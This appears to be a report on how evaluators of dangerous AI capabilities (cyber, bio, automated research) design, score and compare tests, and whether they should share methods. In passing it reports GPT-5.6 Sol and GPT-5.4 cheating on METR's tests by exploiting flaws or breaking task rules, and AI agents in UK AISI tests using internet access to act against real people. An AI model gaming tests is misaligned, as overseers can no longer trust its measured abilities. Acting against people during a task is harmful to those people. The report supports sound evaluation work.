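# Should Evaluators of Dangerous AI Capabilities Share Methods or Work Independently?

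## What evaluators do and what they could agree on

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. An evaluator is any organization that runs such tests and reaches a verdict, for example on whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. Several evaluators now test the same models, and their verdicts sometimes differ. They could remove many of these differences by agreeing on methods, but it is less clear that they should, because a difference is sometimes the only sign that one of them has made a mistake.

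Developers act on these tests because their own safety policies require it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described the usual arrangement in an August 2025 report. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for extra safeguards or a halt. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold is therefore a serious error, because the developer then skips the later steps.

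Governments act on the results too. Under a 2026 US executive order, national security agencies are building a classified test of cyber ability. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of early access to any model above the classified threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience after an OpenAI model beat the country's hardest hacking test (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A good result carries less weight than a bad one, because the science is still too young for a test to certify that a system is safe, as the British government's AI Security Institute judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

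### From threat model to verdict

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested several models in 2026, in different ways, to see whether they could break into a company's network without human help.

An evaluation begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might do the harm and by what steps, which shapes the design of the test. The AI Security Institute holds that if the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the test prompts should show the same inexperience. Testers should give no hints when the worry is a model acting alone.

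Evaluators next *choose the tasks*. Nobody can safely test a real attack on a real company, so they use stand-ins. The smallest is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. A cyber range is larger and simulates a whole network. One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so a model could easily pass the first range and fail the second. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that capture-the-flag exercises may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out an attack.

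*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. For Zero Energy, the testers had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result describes what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get from them. The tools that evaluators give models also matter, and can change over time. UK AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests to match what a real attacker would have. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had used this access to act against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests and later resumed most of its work under tighter controls. The institute's scores from before and after the pause may therefore reflect different conditions.

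Evaluators then have to *score* the results. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 runs out of 12. Another evaluator might count a run that crashed or ran out of budget as a failure instead of leaving it out, and would then report a lower success rate whenever that happened. Written answers are harder to score than break-ins. UK AISI has a language model grade them using an expert's rubric, and calibrates the model against grades from human experts.

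Evaluators still have to *compare a score with a threshold*, even when the score is 12 out of 12. A developer's policy might call for extra safeguards once a model can "compromise a well-defended corporate network without help". Two careful people could look at the same 12 runs and disagree about whether Zero Energy is well defended. UK AISI says it aims to settle such questions by defining in advance which results would count as above each threshold.

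The last stage is the *verdict*, which doesn't depend only on whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who compared only the verdicts would have recorded agreement and missed METR's view on the threshold.

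### Who the evaluators are

Developers' own teams know their systems best and run tests throughout development. The main government evaluators are UK AISI and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, long known as CAISI and, by November 2026, as CAISSI. Outside government, METR concentrates on autonomous work such as AI research, Apollo Research on models that scheme against their developers, the company Irregular on hacking, and SecureBio on biology. Some outsiders have recently begun working inside the companies as "embedded" evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, and the research organizations Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators.

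### Three senses of independence

Nearly everyone in this field wants evaluators to be "independent", but the word covers three different things.

*Institutional independence* means that an evaluator's money, access and right to publish do not depend on the developer or on another evaluator. More than 100 researchers and organization leaders set out a version of it in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that an AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment conditional on what it finds. In practice, institutional independence comes in degrees. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that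 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Governments can also apply pressure. Officials at the American center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

*Methodological independence* means the evaluator chooses its own tasks, elicitation and scoring. An evaluator can have this without being institutionally independent. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer's own staff can run a new assessment with their own methods, provided they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests.

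*Statistical independence* means that knowing one evaluator's error doesn't help you predict another's. Nobody can write this into a contract. Separate funding and methods make it more likely but don't guarantee it.

In July 2026, two government institutes, one British and one American, published a joint assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Neither institute depends on Moonshot. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the tasks in such a benchmark were broken so that no model could solve them, both institutes would underrate the model by the same amount. A third evaluator with no ties to either could run the same benchmark and make the same error, and the agreement of all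 three would provide about as much evidence as one evaluator's result.

Even evaluators with different funders and different tests can miss the same problems. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, and Apollo concludes that no test of the final version could have caught it.

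Evaluators with little institutional independence can also make almost unrelated measurement errors. For example, a developer might pay one contractor to measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory and another to run automated quizzes. Their errors could still have a shared source if both contractors hope for more work from the developer. This report later gives a fairly simple mathematical account of how much less useful a second opinion is when errors overlap.

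### Harmonization, stage by stage

Harmonization is agreement among evaluators on some part of their work. It can range from total isolation to identical tests. Evaluators could share any one stage and keep the rest to themselves, and each choice has its own drawbacks.

| Stage | What evaluators would share | What they would gain | What error could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker, the target and the route to harm | Tests that answer the same question | A route to harm that nobody thought of |
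| Tasks | The same challenges or ranges | Scores that compare directly | Broken or unrealistic tasks |
| Elicitation | Minimum tools, budget and effort | Fewer low scores from half-hearted testing | A common failure to draw out the model's full ability |
| Scoring | Rules for attempts, partial success and failed runs | Numbers with the same meaning | A biased grader |
| Threshold | The level of ability that calls for action | One line for everybody to act on | A line in the wrong place |
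| Verdict | A rule for getting from results to a conclusion | Predictable decisions | Faulty reasoning from sound data |
| Reporting | A common description of what each evaluator did | Disagreements that readers can trace to a cause | Very little, if the format leaves room for the unexpected |

Sharing one stage of an evaluation can make disagreement at another more informative. If two evaluators use different tasks and different thresholds, a split verdict might mean only that their thresholds differ. If they use the same threshold, the split must have another cause, which is worth investigating. Shared reporting has a similar effect. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ, which is hard to do unless each evaluator describes its methods in enough detail.

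Some proposals already mix the two approaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standardized process and report structure but leaves auditors free to choose specific methods and define their own measures. Practice is some way behind such proposals. In September 2026, Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and wrote that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. A few evaluators have begun to adopt AEF-1, an early standard for the terms of their work.

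### Checking a method or replacing it

How much evaluators should share also depends on what a second evaluation is for. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions. For *confirmation*, an outsider checks the developer's own work by rerunning the tests, reviewing their design, or examining whether the conclusions follow from the results. For *robustness*, the outsider tests the same safety claim with a different method of their choosing. For *supplementation*, the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and helps build the tests more than check a claim.

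An evaluator will struggle to confirm a developer's result without access to the developer's method, and it needs the same prompts and scoring rules to rerun the test faithfully. It can check whether the result is robust only if it is free to change those prompts and rules.

METR (2026) illustrates the difference in its review of Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. When METR tried to confirm the argument, it found that a staff survey central to it provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from other methods, including its own evaluations of the model. If METR had relied only on those methods, it would have accepted the conclusion without noticing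 how weak Anthropic's argument was.

The new embedded projects at OpenAI divide along similar lines, although they deal more with models' behavior than with dangerous capabilities. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own evaluations, which is confirmation in the Forum's terms. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's project is supplementation and should not count as a second opinion.

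The Forum suggests that some targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from any threshold, and it sees a case for adding robustness for models near one. That seems sensible, but someone first has to judge how far a model is from the threshold, based on the same tests.

### The case for each side

The case for shared methods is that decision-makers, such as an official with 30 days of early access or a safety team with a release date, need results that mean the same thing whoever produced them. If one evaluator says yes and another says no after using different networks and budgets, both may have correctly answered different questions. The official is then stuck, or free to pick the convenient answer. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and incompatible methods make that shopping easier. Comparisons between models also need common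 tests. The most striking Zero Energy result, that one model never got in and two others always did, is meaningful only because all three faced the same network.

The case for separate methods is that they can expose errors that a shared method would hide. When evaluators share a flawed test, their results agree, so nobody has a reason to look further. The Federation of American Scientists article makes this complaint about the American cyber threshold. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. Using different methods offers some protection. If a hacking range, a panel of human experts and a study of novices all gave the same result, it would take several unrelated mistakes for that result to be wrong. Any disagreement among them would alert evaluators to a problem.

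That argument depends on the assumption that separate teams make different mistakes. Evaluators may read the same papers, receive the same late version of a model, and run their tests in the same free software, such as the Inspect framework that UK AISI built for the whole field. They could therefore repeat one another's errors without agreeing to share methods. In that case, using separate methods would make their results much harder to compare and give little protection against shared errors.

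## How elicitation and scoring choices change a result

Shared methods are most useful when small differences in method cause large differences in results, and tests from 2026 show that they often do. An evaluator can get a very different result from the same model by changing one setting.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got a time horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the same runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

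To find it, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p(t) is one half. METR can estimate h fairly well if a model fails many of the long tasks, but if it succeeds on most of them, h lies beyond the longest task and METR has to extrapolate.

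Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating, meaning runs where the model got credit by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
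| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

For scale, 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a figure if the model could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives too high a figure if the model couldn't. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

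METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which also had to approve the report. The time-horizon test seems to have contributed little to these conclusions.

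Publishing all three figures was more useful than agreeing on one scoring rule beforehand would have been. If every evaluator had agreed to count cheating as failure, they might all have reported about 11 hours, and nobody comparing their reports would have learned that another scoring rule gives more than 270 hours.

Sol is an extreme case, but METR had seen the problem before. Its first estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

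Statistical choices can also change a result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to regularization, a setting that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR explains that its results become more sensitive to such choices as models fail fewer tasks.

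Longer tasks should help with this. METR's November update added tasks that would take humans far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But no program can check the answer to an open-ended task, so somebody has to judge it. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

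Human judges can also disagree with automatic scoring on ordinary tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate for the AI-written fixes was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

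The number of attempts can matter even more. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, as Stein-Perlman (2025) recounts in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Such jumps are unsurprising, because a model that succeeds on one try in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. Which figure is right depends on the threat model. The 65% applies to a hacker who can make all ten tries and needs only one to work, and the 10% to an attacker who gets a single chance at a closely watched target.

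### The computing budget

Evaluators also have to decide how long a model may work on a task. They usually set the limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in the suite it uses to track cyber time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for the cap. It makes results comparable over time, because old and new models get the same limit and a higher score can't come just from using more tokens. And without a cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

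Limited token budgets make results understate what models can do, as AISI acknowledges. It measured the effect with the security company Irregular in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings.

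AISI's later *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours on AISI's cyber tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. If a policy required extra safeguards at 8 hours, the same models would be well below the threshold when tested with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger.

A token cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found that the tokens needed grow roughly as a power of the time a human would take, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the 2.5 million cap.

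The cost of a single run doesn't explain the low token caps very well. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Costs do add up, though, because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

Larger token budgets don't help in every case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five public benchmarks and measured the average gain over their scores at the usual maximum.

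| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
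| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, the models hardly improved even with about 600 times the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, budgets may matter less for biology tests with written answers than for hacking tests, although AISI treats this as an open question.

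Letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points to their scores when they learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a real attacker would know that an attempt had failed, as someone breaking into a computer usually would.

### The software around the model

A model can't do much in a computer system without a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, keeps track of its earlier work and controls when it stops. When CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, it noted that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and token budget. CAISI used one simple harness, with the same budget for every model on a given benchmark. Its scores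 of 74% for DeepSeek's model and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can therefore be compared with each other, but not safely with a score from another evaluator.

The best-known warning about harnesses comes from Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's security team Project Zero, who used a better one to raise the top score on part of Meta's cyber benchmark from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman comments that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but that Meta was wrong to think its tests showed this.

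Recent evidence is more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a harness shared by all models and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports a larger gap for Claude Opus 4.8 on office-style workflows, with a success rate of 92% in Claude Code and 70% in OpenAI's harness, Codex. On the same tasks, GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one point between harnesses.

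METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had no advantage over METR's own general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 did, if anything, slightly worse in Codex than in Triframe. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. METR suggests this isn't very surprising, because the companies built both products mainly for work with a human user who checks in.

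Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found modest differences, of 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The effects are larger than those percentages suggest. If about half the runs succeeded, success rates typically varied by nearly 3 points between harnesses and about 8 points between models.

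The harness had a much larger effect on token use, with Vats and Golev finding differences of up to 40-fold in the tokens used per solved task. This probably explains some of the disagreement between studies, because a harness that wastes tokens lowers scores only a little when the token budget is large but a lot when it is small. Readers therefore need to know both the harness and the budget to interpret a result.

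Harnesses can also interfere with scoring. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses gave the model a different version of a standard program than the grader used, and 13 runs failed when the grader crashed. In METR's comparison, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found these errors by reading the runs in which one harness did much worse than the other, a gap it could not have seen with a single harness.

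### Comparing models and finding the most they can do

Evaluators use the same tests to compare models with one another and to find the most that a single model can do. The two aims need different settings. OpenAI recommends that a comparison keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, with either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. To find a model's full ability, it recommends the strongest realistic setup, including whatever tools and budget a capable user would have. (Tests of safeguards need something else again, namely the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount.)

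A little algebra shows why one fixed protocol can't do both jobs. Let c be the score a model would get under the best settings for that model, and let g be the points it loses because the protocol falls short of them. The measured score is then s = c − g. For two models A and B,

s_A − s_B = (c_A − c_B) − (g_A − g_B)

The comparison between A and B is accurate whenever both lose the same number of points. If both lose 20, the difference between them is correct, but each score is 20 points too low. An estimate of the most a model can do is accurate only if the loss, g, is close to zero.

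A protocol that reduced g to zero for every model would serve both purposes, but evaluators are unlikely to find one. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models and found no harness that was best for all of them. In METR's early results, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. An evaluator could tailor the harness to each model, but would then be comparing combinations of model and harness. Without a cap on the budget, AISI's cyber suite can't distinguish between the best models, because they solve nearly everything. Comparing models over several years also requires fixed settings, whereas evaluators trying to measure full ability should change settings as soon as somebody finds better ones.

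Equal conditions don't guarantee an accurate comparison either, because a protocol can hold some models back more than others. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low token cap lowers their scores more. For models released over the past year, its estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the lower cap showed progress but understated its speed. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the leading American models could have the same problem, since it also comes from tests with fixed budgets.

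Evaluators can partly correct for differences in token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue to a high limit and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. They could then calculate the success rate at any lower budget from the same data. If evaluators published the success rate at every budget up to the limit, they could compare models at the same budget, and readers could see whether scores were still rising when the test stopped. If they were, the final score is only a lower bound. The method is imperfect because METR tells models how many tokens they have left, and a model that expects 50 million may work differently from one that expects 2.5 million.

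There is no similar shortcut for the harness, so an evaluator who wants both answers has to run the test at least twice. The first run can follow a protocol that every evaluator shares. The second is better left open, because a team that gets a much higher score without cheating has shown that everyone else's setup was too weak. Evaluators could still agree on a minimum. OpenAI asks those who test its models for dangerous capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, but lets them try something stronger. The minimum would have to differ between developers, though, because Codex was the worst of the four harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8 on *PolyWorkBench*.

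## When several evaluators test the same model

Evaluators seldom test a closed model under equal conditions, because its developer decides who gets access, to which version and for how long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run any test on it, so if two evaluators report different results for the same model, their methods probably explain the difference. Open-weight models therefore provide a natural experiment for comparing evaluators, though an imperfect one, since evaluators run the models on different computers and read one another's reports.

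Several evaluators tested three Chinese models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro (April), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July). DeepSeek describes its own tests in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). CAISI tested all three models, and its most detailed report is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AISI reports results for DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Irregular reports separate results for Moonshot's in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The research group Epoch AI tracks how far open-weight models trail the frontier in general.

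Most of these results give a lag, which is the time since a closed model of about the same ability came out. The "frontier" in these comparisons means the most capable models at the time, which have mostly been closed.

| Model | Evaluator | Tasks | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Standard reasoning benchmarks | Maximum reasoning, up to 384,000 tokens of context | 3 to 6 months behind |
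| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | Simple agent; 0.5 or 1 million "weighted" tokens on coding and hacking tasks | About 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Five attempts, 2.5 million tokens each | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones (simulated network) | 100 million tokens per run | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
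| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Benchmarks in four subjects | CAISI's own servers, settings recommended by Z.ai | Level with GPT-5.2, 6 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks only | As above | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Five attempts, 2.5 million tokens each | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | 100 million tokens per run | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
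| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI, jointly | ExploitBench and The Last Ones | 100 million tokens per run on the network | Well below the best US models, above GLM-5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Irregular | Three suites of its own | Irregular's own copy of the model | Above GLM-5.2, below the best closed models |
| Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | An index of overall ability | Various reasoning levels | 4 months behind on average |

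### DeepSeek V4 Pro

Much of the disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro arises because the evaluators measured different things. DeepSeek's figure of 3 to 6 months applies only to reasoning, such as mathematics, science questions and programming contests. DeepSeek wrote that in internal tests of agent work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, V4 Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's standard evaluation included no hacking benchmark.

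CAISI's 8 months covers five subjects, with equal weight for each: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from a table of successes and failures. It then puts ability on a scale where an extra 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

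This method gives each model a single ability for everything, which hides a lot in V4 Pro's case. The model beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's five science and mathematics tests and trailed by one point on the other. But it was 14 points behind on hacking puzzles, 16 on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language, and 17 on abstract reasoning. DeepSeek reported on subjects where its model was strong, and CAISI added subjects where it was weak. Both headline figures can be right. (PortBench and the abstract-reasoning test are also not public, so V4 Pro is unlikely to have seen their tasks in training.)

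AISI's results are even narrower because they cover only hacking. Its 70 narrow tasks each test a particular skill, while The Last Ones requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack. V4 Pro did relatively worse on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 got further than V4 Pro there but was already behind the frontier in hacking when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag behind the frontier on that test must be more than 7 months. AISI summarizes both open-weight models' lag as 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

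Some of the disagreement remains even when evaluators measure the same thing. DeepSeek and CAISI both got 90% for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI had repeated this test to check that its copy of the model was working properly. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek listed 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI found 74% and 79%. The two models were nearly tied in DeepSeek's table but 5 points apart in CAISI's.

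Chance may explain part of this, as CAISI's figure for V4 Pro has a margin of error of almost 3 points. The settings also differed. CAISI capped each task at 500,000 weighted tokens, while DeepSeek allowed 500 steps with a context of up to 512,000 tokens. If V4 Pro needs more tokens than Opus 4.6 to fix the same bug, CAISI's cap would have lowered its score more. Rerunning both models with a higher cap would show whether the cap is the reason.

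Evaluators also disagree about how to convert scores into months of lag. CAISI read DeepSeek's published results as a lag of about 2 months, while DeepSeek had written 3 to 6. On reasoning, V4 Pro had overtaken GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were four to five months old, but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. The lag is shorter when measured against the models it nearly matched than against those it passed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the earliest closed model with the same score on a public index, and gets 2.2 months for V4 Pro. Under CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data, the developer's and CAISI's results are about 6 months apart, more than their headline figures suggest.

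Luck can also distort the measured lag between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to reach a given score tends to be one that got a lucky result. If testers try more closed models than open ones, some closed model will probably get a lucky result early, and open models will look further behind than they are.

Epoch AI's average lag of 4 months also needs careful interpretation. The average gap on its index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks twice as long when measured by one company's progress. The index is also uncertain for individual models. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of that uncertainty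 probably affects all models alike, which would make the lags more reliable than the intervals suggest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a gap of 4 to 8 months, but took it from external data, so it should not count as another measurement.

CAISI reduced one source of error by committing to its suite in advance. There are so many benchmarks that an evaluator choosing among them after seeing the results could produce almost any lag it wanted. For example, V4 Pro looks level with Opus 4.6 on mathematics alone and far behind on PortBench alone. Committing in advance prevents this, but it can't correct a suite that was lopsided from the start, and giving five subjects equal weight isn't necessarily right. CAISI also published a chart that shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside those from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged. The 8-month estimate is better evidence than that chart because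 it uses the whole suite.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 on different hacking tasks, and both found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In AISI's tests, the two models performed about equally at all four difficulty levels, from tasks for technical people with little security experience to tasks for experts. CAISI relied mainly on two benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench's 41 tasks all use recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and more powerful attacks score higher. CTF-Archive has 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges.

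The agreement is useful evidence because the choice of hacking tasks can easily change the result. CAISI's own two benchmarks rank the leading models differently. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Mythos Preview by 71% to 66% on CTF-Archive but lost by 41% to 57% on ExploitBench. An evaluator with only one of these tests could have named the wrong model as the more dangerous hacker. When two different sets of tasks place GLM-5.2 at the same level, that result is less likely to come from a fault in either set.

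But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate studies would be, partly because there were only a few frontier models that GLM-5.2 could plausibly have matched. If there were five, two evaluators guessing at random would still agree a fifth of the time.

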